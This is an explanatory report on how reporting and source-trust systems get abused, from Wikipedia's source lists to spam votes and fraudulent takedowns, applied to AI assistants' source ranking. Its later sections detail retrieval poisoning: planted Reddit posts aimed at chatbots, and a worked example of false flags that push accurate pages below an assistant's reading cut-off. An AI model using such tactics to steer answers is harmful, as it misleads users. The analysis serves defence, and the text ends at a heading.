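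According to the closing statement in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Blacklists Archive.today, Starts Removing 695,000 Archive Links*, defenders of the site relied mainly on its usefulness for checking claims, but an analysis had found that editors could replace most of the links. Because the statement gives these reasons, a reader who disagrees can dispute a specific point, such as the quality of that analysis.

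One editor objected that the closer had acted just over seven hours after the report of tampering, and based on a single incident. Mitchsavl dates the two events about two days apart. In either case, editors had little time to test the new evidence, though others replied that the operator already had a history of malicious conduct.

After the decision, volunteers listed the most-read affected articles and wrote a script to highlight links to the site. French Wikipedia later banned the site too. But an administrator on Meta-Wiki, where Wikipedia's language editions coordinate, declined to blacklist it everywhere because English Wikipedia's editors could not decide for the other editions.

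### Keeping organised groups from deciding

Because closers weigh arguments, a hundred people repeating the same point should carry little more weight than one person making it. Wikipedia also forbids canvassing, which is bringing people into a discussion to push the outcome in a particular direction.

In June 2026, editors used this rule to indefinitely ban Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder and one of its best-known critics. Sanger had proposed WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a group that would bring in more viewpoints, mostly right-leaning ones. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*, he had told his 91,000 followers on X that editors were debating whether to recognise the group, and linked to the debate. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that he was accused of canvassing those followers in support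 of the project.

Sanger called the ban the work of a mob, with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge. Ban discussions are supposed to stay open for at least 72 hours, but this ban was imposed early, lifted, and then restored after the deadline. Many of the people judging Sanger also belonged to the community he had been attacking. But the post was public, and a volunteer administrator had warned him about similar behaviour two months before. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* defends the rule, arguing that outside invitations bring in a selected crowd and prevent other editors from overseeing who takes part.

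The Telegram channel that asked its subscribers to vote down a Community Note was doing much the same thing as canvassing on Wikipedia. Each subscriber's rating went into X's formula, whereas on Wikipedia the subscribers would have had to persuade the editor closing the discussion, and whoever made the request could have been banned for it. The canvassing rule is much weaker against groups that organise in private, because volunteers first have to discover them.

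Sybil accounts, which Wikipedians call sockpuppets, are harder to catch than a public post. In a sockpuppet investigation, an editor lists the accounts and the edits that suggest a single owner, and experienced volunteers compare them. A few trusted users, called CheckUsers, can also examine technical data such as internet addresses. Each case takes skill and time, and someone who varies their habits and connections may escape. Ordinary volunteers have also been losing one clue, because of a change that hides the internet addresses of people who edit without logging in (HaeB and Bri, 2025, *Larry Sanger returns with "Nine Theses on Wikipedia"; WMF publishes transparency report*).

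Wikipedia limits who can edit pages on some contested subjects. The Jerusalem Post reports that only accounts with at least 500 edits over at least 30 days may change pages about Israel and Palestine. Under that rule, the cord maker from the earlier example would need 100,000 edits to qualify all 200 of its accounts. The limit probably wouldn't apply to pages about extension cords, though, because that subject is rarely contested. The software can count edits, but people still have to choose the subjects and deal with accounts that reach 500 through trivial changes. The limit also shuts out honest newcomers.

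Wikipedia keeps edits and discussions in public logs, so anyone can look up who said what. This helps investigators, but it also exposes volunteers. In August 2025 the House Oversight Committee (2025), which was investigating organised efforts to bias Wikipedia, asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, for the names, internet addresses and other identifying details of editors whom Wikipedia had disciplined. The foundation was reviewing the request the next day, according to NBC Palm Springs (2025). It rarely hands over such data, and granted one of 30 requests in the first half of 2025, according to HaeB and Bri. Anyone who builds a public system for judging sources would have to expect similar demands.

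### Coordinated editing about Israel and Palestine

The Arbitration Committee, a panel of 15 elected volunteers, rules on serious disputes about editors' conduct. In December 2024 it acted on coordination outside Wikipedia. The Jerusalem Post reports that it banned two editors indefinitely and restricted three others. Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* (2025) links three of the sanctioned editors to a Wikipedia channel on the Discord chat server of Tech for Palestine, an activist group.

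A wider case about the same subject closed on 23 January 2025. The committee barred eight editors from the topic, two of them pro-Israel, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Topic Bans 8 Editors from Israel-Palestine Area* (2025). It also created a new penalty that lets an editor make no more than a third of their edits on the conflict in any 30-day period (Bri, 2025, *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed*). The penalty is aimed at editors whose accounts exist to fight over one subject, but they can comply by making enough harmless edits elsewhere.

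The committee later reviewed a dossier about the Discord channel and found that it had already addressed the concerns adequately. It banned one more editor named in the dossier, but Jewish Journal reports that the committee based the ban on separate evidence of coordination. Pro-Israel groups had also organised. A motion recorded on Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noticeboard describes one or more banned editors who had canvassed discussions since at least October 2023 and asked others to make pro-Israel edits for them.

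Banning editors does not reverse what they did. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee punishes conduct, such as misrepresenting sources or closing a debate alone to secure a result, and leaves decisions about content to other editors. The same problem arises if an operator removes fake accounts but does not restore the trust scores they lowered.

In June 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia downgraded the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, to generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but kept a higher rating for it on other subjects. On 17 January 2025, six days before the topic bans became official, ADL (2025) named five of the eight editors as part of a campaign to undermine the group's credibility. The ADL has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the committee did not rule that the downgrade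 was wrong. If all five took part in the discussion, they were only about 4% of the participants, too few to decide most votes. But when a discussion is decided by argument, five active people who know the rules and supply much of the evidence can have far more influence than they would in a vote.

In undisclosed paid editing, the commercial equivalent, a company pays someone to improve its article while posing as an ordinary volunteer. One competent account can do this, so there may be no campaign to notice. The June 2026 issue of The Signpost (2026) covered public-relations editing in a "disinformation report". When Sanger proposed making indefinite blocks extremely rare, one editor replied that volunteers could never hold back PR firms and interested governments without such blocks. That is one volunteer's opinion, but it is consistent with the weakness of a system that has to judge people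 by what they write.

### When administrators are the attackers

Canvassing rules and blocks work only if the people enforcing them are reasonably fair. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) describes how a small group of editors seized control of Croatian Wikipedia, where enforcement was unfair from at least 2011 to 2020, and introduced content that reflected far-right narratives. The group included administrators, who can block other users. They reversed dissenters' edits and banned the dissenters, using powers meant to protect a wiki from manipulation.

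According to The Record, one claim on the site was that the European Union had used propaganda to trick Croatians into joining. The group also cited far-right news sites to disparage left-wing and liberal politicians. A Facebook page began exposing the worst articles in 2013, and other editors tried several times to regain control, but the Wikimedia Foundation did not publish its 61-page assessment until 2021.

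Critics' appeals to the wider Wikimedia community, through a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, also failed. The assessment, quoted by The Signpost (2021), called that failure evidence of a "significant weakness" in how the global community governs itself. Few outsiders could read Croatian, so most people who could overrule the administrators could not judge the articles themselves.

Serbian Wikipedia was similar in size and age and faced similar threats, but it did not fail in the same way. The researchers attribute much of the difference to how each community had set up its institutions, so capture was not inevitable for a small wiki. But an operator with a separate volunteer panel for each language would also be vulnerable to capture, and would need someone outside each panel who could read its decisions and had the authority to reverse them.

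### The charge of political bias

Sanger made the fullest case against the source list in 2025 in *Abolish source blacklists*, one of nine theses on reforming Wikipedia. He points out that editors grade *The New York Times*, CNN and *The Nation* as generally reliable while deprecating Breitbart, the Daily Caller and *The Epoch Times*. He argues that Wikipedia omits true stories when only disfavoured outlets report them. His examples include Hunter Biden's laptop and the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Sanger would drop the list, allow far more sources and tell readers who is making each controversial claim.

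Senator Ted Cruz took up the complaint that October in a letter to the Wikimedia Foundation, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*. Cruz contrasted the top rating of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a left-leaning civil rights group, with the blacklisting of the conservative Heritage Foundation. He also argued that the bias spreads to AI because every major language model has learned from Wikipedia. *US Lawmakers Pen Letter to Wikimedia Foundation Expressing 'Concern' Over Anti-Israel Bias* (Walker, 2025) reports that a bipartisan group of 23 lawmakers wrote to the foundation in April 2025 about alleged anti-Israel bias rather than the list.

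A separate, procedural objection is that no vote or panel ever ratified the list, a point that *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, an essay by the critic Ashley Rindsberg, stresses. Wikipedia presents the list as a summary of past discussions rather than a policy, but Sanger says editors treat it as binding. The criticism is fair for any grade that rests on two short conversations, but much weaker for the decisions on the ADL and archive.today, which drew well over a hundred people each.

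The Wikimedia Foundation said during the ADL dispute that it does not intervene when the community classifies a source. Editors have answered Sanger in more detail. In the discussion below HaeB and Bri's article, one argued that an encyclopedia should reflect what most experts currently accept, and should not give space to minority views just because they might later prove right. Another conceded that some decisions were questionable but said this did not discredit the list. The first editor later came to support reviewing the blacklist periodically, because an outlet can improve and the original discussion may have involved too narrow a group.

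Unequal grades for left-wing and right-wing outlets do not prove bias, because one side's outlets may have worse records. Editors also give low grades to left-wing sites such as Daily Kos and Occupy Democrats, though that doesn't prove that they apply the same standard to both sides. A fair test for bias needs a measure of reliability that does not come from Wikipedia.

*Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022) tried to provide one. The researchers matched nearly 30 million citations from English Wikipedia with political scores for news outlets and with factual ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating site. About 3 million citations, to 689 outlets, had both. They found a moderate liberal lean in the choice of news sources, even after allowing for factual reliability. The lean appeared across topics, including sport, as The Signpost's *Recent research*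 (2023) notes. Only 1,467 of the 3 million citations, about one in 2,000, went to outlets with the lowest factual rating.

This supports Sanger's general complaint, but it measures which outlets editors cite, and they may prefer familiar newspapers even without the list. The factual ratings are also fairly rough, since Media Bias/Fact Check may rate an outlet after reviewing as few as ten headlines and five stories. The researchers could therefore have missed some differences in reliability between outlets.

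In a direct comparison, Wikipedia's grades only loosely matched the Iffy index, a list of unreliable news sites that draws on the same rating site. That could mean that Wikipedia's editors are biased, that the index is poor, or that the two use different standards. Wikipedia's editors have also rejected Ad Fontes Media, an outside rater that publishes a well-known chart of media bias. This evidence doesn't settle whether Fox News deserves a lower grade than CNN. The Americans whom Pennycook and Rand surveyed also disagreed about mainstream outlets.

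Discussion can also make a lean worse over time. Sanger says that most conservatives who worked on political articles have left in disgust. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson, who views the source rules more favourably, also found that editors sympathetic to fringe theories or conservatism left after losing these disputes. If the losing side leaves, the remaining editors will reach consensus more easily and be less likely to change an old grade when they reconsider it.

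### What an assistant could borrow

An operator could ask for reasons, as Wikipedia does. If the cord maker's 200 accounts report a safety agency's page as outdated, the operator can ask which newer standard the page contradicts. If none of them can name one, their number doesn't strengthen the case. A link to the new standard from one honest user may be enough to show that the page is outdated. The attacker could use an AI model to write 200 different explanations, but somebody would only have to check the evidence they cite.

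Recording decisions would save work, because a reviewer facing a second wave of flags could look up the earlier decision and ask what had changed. The records should include the subject and dates, as Wikipedia's do for CNET, so that one bad period does not count against a site forever. They would also make appeals more useful than SlopStop's, because people could dispute the recorded reasons. On Wikipedia, an editor could look back through the record and find that the first discussion had never dealt with 112 Ukraine.

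Wikipedia's editors wrote their source grades for an encyclopedia, so the grades don't always suit an AI assistant. A deprecated newspaper can still be the right source when a user asks what that newspaper has published. An operator that imported the grades would also inherit every dispute about the list and apply the grades to readers who had no part in the discussions. The grades don't transfer well between languages either. Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media, and several other language editions have cited pro-Russian sites that English Wikipedia blacklisted.

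Wikipedia's method is also slow and covers few sites. The archive.today decision took 13 days despite urgent evidence and 200 volunteers, while Germain's hot dog article reached assistants within 24 hours. At Wikipedia's minimum of two discussions with two participants each, grading a million domains would take four million comments. An operator could hold proper discussions about the few hundred sites its assistant cites most, but a page planted yesterday on a new domain would have no grade.

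The community is the hardest part of Wikipedia to copy. Editors spend years learning the rules and watching one another, and they care what happens to the articles. Somebody who asks an assistant about extension cords wants an answer and has little reason to spend two months debating the source. An operator could pay reviewers to do that work, but then the operator would be judging the sources, and critics like Sanger and Cruz would direct their complaints at it.

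## How have reporting systems been abused?

Wikipedia's editors can spend two weeks arguing about one source. Email providers, search engines and social networks receive far too many reports for that, so they often act after a brief check or none at all. Some attackers have exploited this by sending false complaints to get material that harms them removed, and others by sending false approvals to clear material that helps them, such as their own spam.

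### Voting spam into the inbox

Webmail users can usually correct the spam filter by reporting spam that reached the inbox or by marking a message in the junk folder as "not spam". People make honest mistakes in both kinds of report, as the SpamOrHam volunteers did, but spammers have also filed false reports on purpose.

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes a "vote gaming attack", in which a spammer takes over many other people's webmail accounts and uses bots to vote "not spam" when spam arrives in them. The filter counts these votes as evidence that the messages are legitimate, so the computers sending them can keep sending spam for longer.

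Researchers studied four months of votes from a large webmail provider. They grouped accounts with similar patterns, a method called clustering, and identified 1.1 million that attackers might have taken over. The false positive rate was 0.17%, which normally means that the method wrongly identified 0.17% of the innocent accounts. Even at that low rate, a provider with 100 million innocent users would wrongly accuse 170,000 of them. A rule against new accounts would have done little to stop the attack, because the stolen accounts belonged to real people who may have used them for years.

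Microsoft described a similar scheme at Hotmail in a 2010 lawsuit, but with accounts created for the purpose. The company alleged that the defendants had opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports that they allegedly moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes.

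An associate of the main defendant then allegedly told Microsoft that the messages weren't spam, and pointed to all the users who had moved them out of the junk folder. Microsoft believed this and unblocked the messages. A person had reviewed the case, but the evidence came from votes that the defendants had cast themselves.

They could also monitor their results. *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) quotes the complaint's allegation that they joined two Microsoft feedback programmes under false pretences to get detailed data about their own mail. The main defendant had already paid Microsoft $2 million to settle an earlier spam lawsuit, which was not enough of a deterrent if the new allegations were true.

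Claburn reports that one defendant allegedly sold verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. At that price, the cord maker's 200 accounts would have cost $3. Requiring a verified phone number would make an attack more expensive, but attackers can get around a minimum account age by waiting. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes their makers were probably storing them for later use as "pre-aged inventory". It lists the accounts under fraud and does not say that anyone used them for false reports.

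### Making a live article disappear from Google

In 2025 the journalist Jack Poulson searched Google for the exact title of one of his articles and could not find the article. Two of his articles were missing from Google's results, along with one by the Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF), an American group that defends journalists. Poulson says in 404 Media's *Journalist Discovers Google Vulnerability That Allowed People to Disappear Specific Pages* that he found the problem only "by complete coincidence." All three articles were about the same technology executive. FPF's article, about earlier attempts to suppress Poulson's reporting, was still at the top of the results on Bing and DuckDuckGo.

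Somebody abused Google's *Refresh Outdated Content* tool, which updates search results. According to its help page, people can use the tool to report that a page they do not own has disappeared or changed significantly, but they are not supposed to use it to report that a page is wrong. If Google agrees that the page no longer exists, it removes the page from search results.

FPF worked out how the attack seems to have operated:

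1. The attacker took the address of a real article and changed the capitalisation of a few letters, so that "report" might become "rePort". The altered address led to an error page.
2. The attacker told Google that the page at the altered address no longer existed.
3. Google's crawler visited the altered address and found the error.
4. Google's removal system apparently ignored the difference in capitalisation, so it delisted the real article as well. It did not check whether that article was still online.

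Whenever Google listed FPF's article again, somebody sent a new request with different capital letters. FPF found nine requests against its own article and 21 against Poulson's two, all between 7 May and 23 June 2025. Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, showed the requests and let owners cancel them, but FPF did not know about them until Poulson noticed that its article was missing.

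FPF says it could not identify the attacker because Google does not document who submits these requests. According to Google's help page, however, users must log in "in order to prevent abuse". The executive did not respond to FPF's questions, and no published evidence establishes who sent the requests.

Google first told FPF that it had relisted the affected pages and that the problem had affected only "a tiny fraction of websites". After more questions, it confirmed that it had fixed the flaw but declined to say anything else. Outsiders therefore don't know how many pages disappeared or when Google learned of the problem. The fix stopped the next known attempt. Two days after FPF published its findings, somebody used the same method against that article and a new one by Poulson, and Google denied both requests.

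Google had received a warning about the tool two years earlier. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Remove Outdated Content Tool Remove Competitor Pages?* (2023) reports that Brandon Mercer of Hearst Newspapers had tested the tool and found that anyone could use it to delist a live news article within hours. Google's Danny Sullivan doubted that the tool could do this but promised to look into it.

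That version was simpler and did not need the altered capitals. Poulson's *The dirty tricks of reputation management* describes an executive at another major American publication who noticed "hundreds of removals" of its articles. As a test, the publication delisted an old *New York Times* article. The executive is anonymous, so nobody else can check the account, but it fits Mercer's.

The tool's users only had to claim that a page no longer existed. A program can check that in seconds by opening the right page, but Google's program opened the wrong one, and nobody outside the company could see the mistake until an article went missing.

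### Copyright notices against competitors

Copyright law gives search engines a strong reason to act on reports. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, an online service risks losing its protection from certain copyright claims if it doesn't quickly remove material after a valid notice. An assistant's operator would not face the same legal pressure to act on a flag about a source's quality.

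Google's *Complaint* (2023), filed in a lawsuit against two men it believed lived in Vietnam, alleged that they had used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. Google suspected that notices against another half a million addresses were also fraudulent. The men appeared to be connected with websites selling printed T-shirts, and many of their targets were competing shops.

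The complaint describes obviously fraudulent notices. Some claimed to come from Amazon, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Lakers, and others gave the company name as "TESTTT" or "this is funny game". Every sender had to swear under penalty of perjury to be the copyright owner or the owner's representative, but that penalty does little to deter somebody using a false name in another country. Google also linked one defendant to a YouTube video that advertised fake complaints as a way to reach the top of Google's results in three minutes.

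Google uses both software and people to review notices. It receives requests covering more than 600 million web addresses a year, and it acknowledges that it will probably remove an address if the notice contains all the required information. In the worst case, the defendants targeted more than 35,000 of one retailer's addresses between August and December 2022. The retailer and its sellers lost over $5 million in revenue, and Google lost between $2 million and $3 million.

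The 117,000 addresses equal only about 0.02% of the number Google handles in a year. Even if Google decided nearly all the others correctly, the retailer still lost its Christmas traffic. An operator that measures only the overall accuracy of its flags could miss a serious attack on one site.

In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a default judgment that permanently bans the defendants from sending false copyright notices or creating Google accounts. The defendants never appeared in court, so nobody tested Google's evidence at a trial. Google did not ask for money, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*.

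Some people use copyright notices to hide news about themselves or their clients. They copy an unwelcome article onto another website, backdate the copy and then report the original as stolen. Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022) reports that Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, a public database of takedown requests, found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to use this trick. Lumen's *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet* reports that two rounds of research found more than 89,000 apparently fraudulent notices in total.

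An attacker can copy a text, give the copy an earlier date, and link to it as the "original". This fools a reviewer who asks for evidence but does not check where it came from. Some attackers have also forged legal documents. Harvard Law School's *Shine on* describes research by the law professor Eugene Volokh, who used Lumen to examine about 700 court orders that people had sent to Google over four years. Nearly 200 were highly suspect, and Volokh confirmed that 80 were forgeries.

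A public database also lets victims look for other attacks by the same group. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) reports that a writer whose article was targeted searched Lumen for "completely infringing", an odd phrase in the notices, and found 180 notices with identical text, all from fake companies with "Media Corporation" in their names. A reviewer who saw only one of these notices might have thought it was ordinary.

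### Mass reporting on Facebook

Groups have also used Facebook's abuse reporting system to silence people. In early 2022, Meta removed a network of about 200 accounts run from Russia. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* says the network's members falsely accused people of hate speech, bullying and using fake identities. Most of the targets were in Ukraine and Russia, and the network submitted hundreds or thousands of complaints against some of them. The complaints increased in mid-February, just before the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

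Members of the network chose their targets in a Facebook group that appeared to be about cooking and had about 50 members when Meta closed it. They used a mixture of genuine, duplicate and fake accounts, so a search for fake accounts alone would have missed part of the network. An even smaller group, of five accounts, worked against Community Notes during the 2024 British election.

A network in Vietnam targeted government critics. DISARM Foundation's *Incident I00082*, which quotes Meta's findings from 2021, describes how some members made fake profiles with a real activist's name and gender, then reported the activist's own account as an impersonation. A reviewer who compared the two profiles would have found a real match that the attackers had created. Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, says the network also sent hundreds or thousands of complaints against its targets.

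None of these Meta reports gives the share of false complaints that succeeded, but some mass reporting evidently works. Global Voices' *How Vietnam's state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023) reports that it led to frequent suspensions of the page of Viet Tan, a group often targeted by the government's online supporters. The article doesn't establish that these supporters were the people behind the network Meta removed.

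Meta began developing its policy against mass reporting in early 2021. By August 2022, it had removed about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages in Indonesia, where members replaced letters with numbers when they discussed their targets. Meta had been removing some networks only after manual investigations. Its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) says the company was still working to detect mass reporting and other new kinds of abuse automatically.

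### Manipulating posts and votes to reach AI answers

By 2026, companies were manipulating online discussions to change what AI assistants say. The best-known case involves r/biohackers, a Reddit forum for people who experiment with their own health. Its moderators say in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been secretly filling the forum with posts for chatbots to pick up.

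Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that the moderators banned new standalone posts on both subjects and moved the discussions into weekly threads. These rules also restrict honest members who want to ask about a hormone treatment. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, adds that marketing firms used AI agents to produce the posts. The entry summarises press coverage, so it does not independently confirm the moderators' account.

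Reddit is an attractive target because assistants cite it often. Between August 2024 and June 2025, it was the most cited site in Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, and the second most cited in ChatGPT, according to figures in PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. The article also reports that the people behind these campaigns use accounts with established posting histories.

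Fake posts are content poisoning, but votes can help them succeed. MyWifeQuitHerJob's *How Sellers Game Reddit to Control What AI Recommends* describes a pattern in which a new account asks for a product recommendation, older accounts name the same two or three brands, and coordinated upvotes push the thread higher. Like false "not spam" votes, these upvotes make planted material look as though ordinary users approved it. The source is an e-commerce blog that inferred coordination from the accounts' histories, so this is much weaker evidence than Microsoft's or Google's investigations.

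No published case appears to show someone using an assistant's feedback buttons to remove a competing source. But few assistants have a button for flagging sources, so the lack of cases doesn't mean that one would be safe.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the five kinds of abuse.

| System | Who could report | What a report triggered | Was the target told? | How the abuse came to light | What changed |
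|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not spam" votes | Anyone with an account, including a stolen one | The filter counted the vote | No single target; recipients got more spam | Ramachandran and colleagues analysed votes; Microsoft gave no details about Hotmail | A new detection method; a lawsuit by Microsoft |
| Google's Refresh Outdated Content tool | Anyone logged in to Google | Delisting, if the reported address gave an error | Owners could check a dashboard; FPF learned by chance | Poulson searched for a missing article | Google fixed the flaw and relisted pages |
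| Copyright notices to Google | Anyone who completed the form | Usually delisting, if the notice looked complete | Google's complaint does not say | Google's investigation; searches of Lumen | Google restored pages and won an injunction |
| Facebook abuse reports | Any user | Meta does not disclose this | Meta says it alerts targets when possible | Meta's own investigation | Meta removed the Russian network |
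| Reddit votes | Any Reddit user | A thread moved up or down | No single target | Moderators and readers noticed patterns | r/biohackers restricted two subjects |

The number of accounts an attacker needed depended on how much a single report could do. One request was enough to delist an article through Google's outdated-content tool, and 65 accounts were enough to threaten 117,000 web addresses with copyright notices. The defendants in the Hotmail case allegedly needed millions of accounts because the filter weighed many people's votes. Counting votes made an attack harder, but not hard enough to stop somebody who could make money from spam.

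The attackers also controlled the evidence that operators checked. They supplied an address that led to an error page, a completed copyright form, a backdated article or a fake profile that matched a real one. Some of this evidence passed an automatic check, and Microsoft's staff allegedly accepted voting statistics that the spammers had created. A review offers little protection if the reviewer looks only at evidence from the person making the report.

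Many attackers could see whether they had succeeded and then try again. Anyone can search Google to check whether an article is missing, which would explain how the attacker knew when to send another request against FPF. The Hotmail defendants allegedly had access to Microsoft's data about their mail.

People notice a removed page more easily than a bad page that has been protected. Poulson knew the missing article existed and could search for it. A person who receives a spam message has no reason to suspect somebody voted for it, and a person who reads a biased product recommendation may never learn about the upvotes behind it. The published cases therefore probably underrepresent false approvals. They also include only attacks that somebody discovered, so they can't show how often such attacks succeed.

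As with Community Notes, outsiders were most useful when they could examine records, such as those in Search Console and Lumen. Facebook has no comparable public record of abuse reports, so the Russian network's targets could not have looked up who reported them or learned that the accusations came from a cooking group.

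## How could false flags change an assistant's answers?

The attackers in those cases wanted to remove somebody else's page or get their own spam approved. An attacker may not need to do either to change an AI assistant's answer. An assistant reads only some of the pages it retrieves, so false flags can change its answer by lowering the rank of accurate pages just enough that it doesn't read them. If the operator also trains its model on user feedback, false votes can change the model's answers without affecting any page's rank.

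### Pushing accurate pages below the cut-off

Suppose a user asks whether a thin extension cord can safely run a space heater, and the assistant finds five pages. A, B and C are accurate. The cord maker from the earlier example planted P and Q, which both recommend the thin cord. The assistant ranks pages by relevance times trust and reads the top three. Every trust score starts at 1, so relevance alone decides the ranking, and the assistant reads A, B and C.

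The cord maker then uses its accounts to flag A and B until their trust scores halve.

| Page | Content | Relevance | Trust after the flags | Relevance × trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accurate | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B | Accurate | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| C | Accurate | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| P | Planted | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Q | Planted | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |

The assistant now reads C, P and Q, so two of its three sources carry the planted claim. Nobody has edited P or Q, and A and B are still online. A smaller cut in trust would also have worked, since A ranks below Q once its trust drops below 0.78, and B does once its trust drops below 0.82.

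Researchers call this kind of attack "bad-mouthing" and the opposite tactic, inflating one's own score, "ballot stuffing", according to *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey of rating systems. The survey also describes a problem with newcomers, which most systems give an arbitrary or neutral starting score because they have no record. That is how P and Q can start level with a safety agency's page. If honest users later flag P, the cord maker can publish the same text on a new site with a fresh score, but the agency can't abandon its address as easily.

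The same flags would achieve little if there were more good pages. Suppose there are twenty accurate pages, all with a relevance of at least 0.80. Halving the trust of two leaves eighteen above P, and the assistant still reads three accurate pages. In general, if *n* accurate pages start above the planted ones and the assistant reads *k* pages, an attacker who wants *m* planted pages among them has to push down this many accurate pages:

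*n* − (*k* − *m*)

In the five-page example, that is 3 − (3 − 2) = 2, and with twenty accurate pages it is 19. Reading more pages also helps. If the assistant read all five pages in the example, flags could not change which ones it saw.

False flags are therefore most useful to attackers on subjects that few reliable pages cover. With enough flags, an attacker could turn a subject with two or three good pages into a data void like the one Germain exploited in the hot dog test.

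Counting pages can make an answer look safer than it is, because several pages may belong to one site. If four organisations each published five of the twenty accurate pages, and the operator applied flags to whole domains, the cord maker would have to discredit only four sites instead of 19 pages.

### How a penalty reaches unrelated questions

A domain-wide penalty also affects questions unrelated to the original complaint. Suppose the safety agency that publishes page A also has the best page about smoke alarms, which nobody has flagged. That page has a relevance of 0.90, and the next best page, from a shop, has a relevance of 0.50. After the false flags halve the agency's trust score, its smoke alarm page scores 0.45 and the shop's page ranks first.

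Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, observed a related problem in an experiment. Their system gives each source one reliability score. When a user marks an answer as correct or incorrect, it raises or lowers the scores of the sources behind the answer, and the sources that contributed most change most. It then ranks documents with a blend instead of a product:

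score = (1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability

The weight α sets how much reliability counts. The researchers built six sources with different amounts of corrupted text and asked questions with known answers. When all six sources covered the same subjects, using the reliability scores raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 31% to between 43% and 50%, depending on how the system measured each source's contribution. With entirely clean sources and no reliability scores, accuracy was 44%.

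When each source held different documents, accuracy rose only from 29% to about 30%. The researchers attribute this to the system sometimes choosing irrelevant documents because their source had a high score. False flags would cause the opposite error, making the system pass over the most relevant document because its source has a low score.

The choice of α matters in the five-page example too. Lu and colleagues used 0.5 in their first setting and 0.2 in their second. With α at 0.5 and the same trust scores as in the table, the assistant still reads C, P and Q. At 0.2, A scores 0.82, so the assistant still reads A, along with C and P. A smaller weight limits the effect of honest flags as much as that of false ones.

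The way the system rescales reliability could undo that protection, because the lowest-scoring source always gets 0 and the highest always gets 1. If false flags put A and B slightly below three sources with equal scores, rescaling would turn that small gap into the largest possible one. A would then score 0.72 and B 0.68, and both planted pages would return to the top three even with α at 0.2.

### What experiments on feedback show

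No published experiment appears to have tested false flags against the sources an AI assistant cites. The evidence for the ranking route comes from systems that learn from clicks or from ratings of answers or other things.

In the closest study of source flags, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), honest reviewers flagged cited sources 128 times as outdated, irrelevant or untrustworthy. The most common complaints in their 77 written comments on web sources were that a page came from a partisan or otherwise non-objective outlet (17 comments) or was an opinion piece (16). Few comments, then, identified a specific false statement, so a false flag that only called a newspaper biased would look much like many of the genuine ones.

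Attacks on click-based rankings have a stronger theoretical basis. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) studied algorithms that reorder a list as they learn what people click. In their "attack-then-quit" method, the attacker starts by making one item appear to get every click and its rivals none, then stops after a short period. The algorithm still keeps that item at the top for nearly all later searches.

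The researchers proved that the number of clicks an attacker must alter grows more slowly than the number of searches. If it grew with the square root of the number of searches, for example, controlling a million searches would take 1,000 altered clicks and controlling 100 million would take 10,000, so the altered share would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, proved similar results for several other algorithms.

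But Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker can alter the clicks the algorithm receives, and even erase real ones, whereas somebody with 200 fake accounts can only add feedback. The proofs therefore show that a short attack can have a lasting effect on a ranking, but not how many false flags it would take. The assumption is more realistic for small sites, because if a page gets no honest feedback in a month, all the feedback it does get comes from the attacker.

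False ratings have also distorted a live system. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines a public registry in which users rate AI agents. In one group of working agents, 81% had scores affected by feedback that the researchers attributed to Sybil accounts. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the suspect ones lowered the median score by 15.9 points. The suspect ratings inflated the agents' scores, which shows that people will fake ratings when a score matters, but not that they would use the same accounts against competitors.

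### A Microsoft system that acts on ratings

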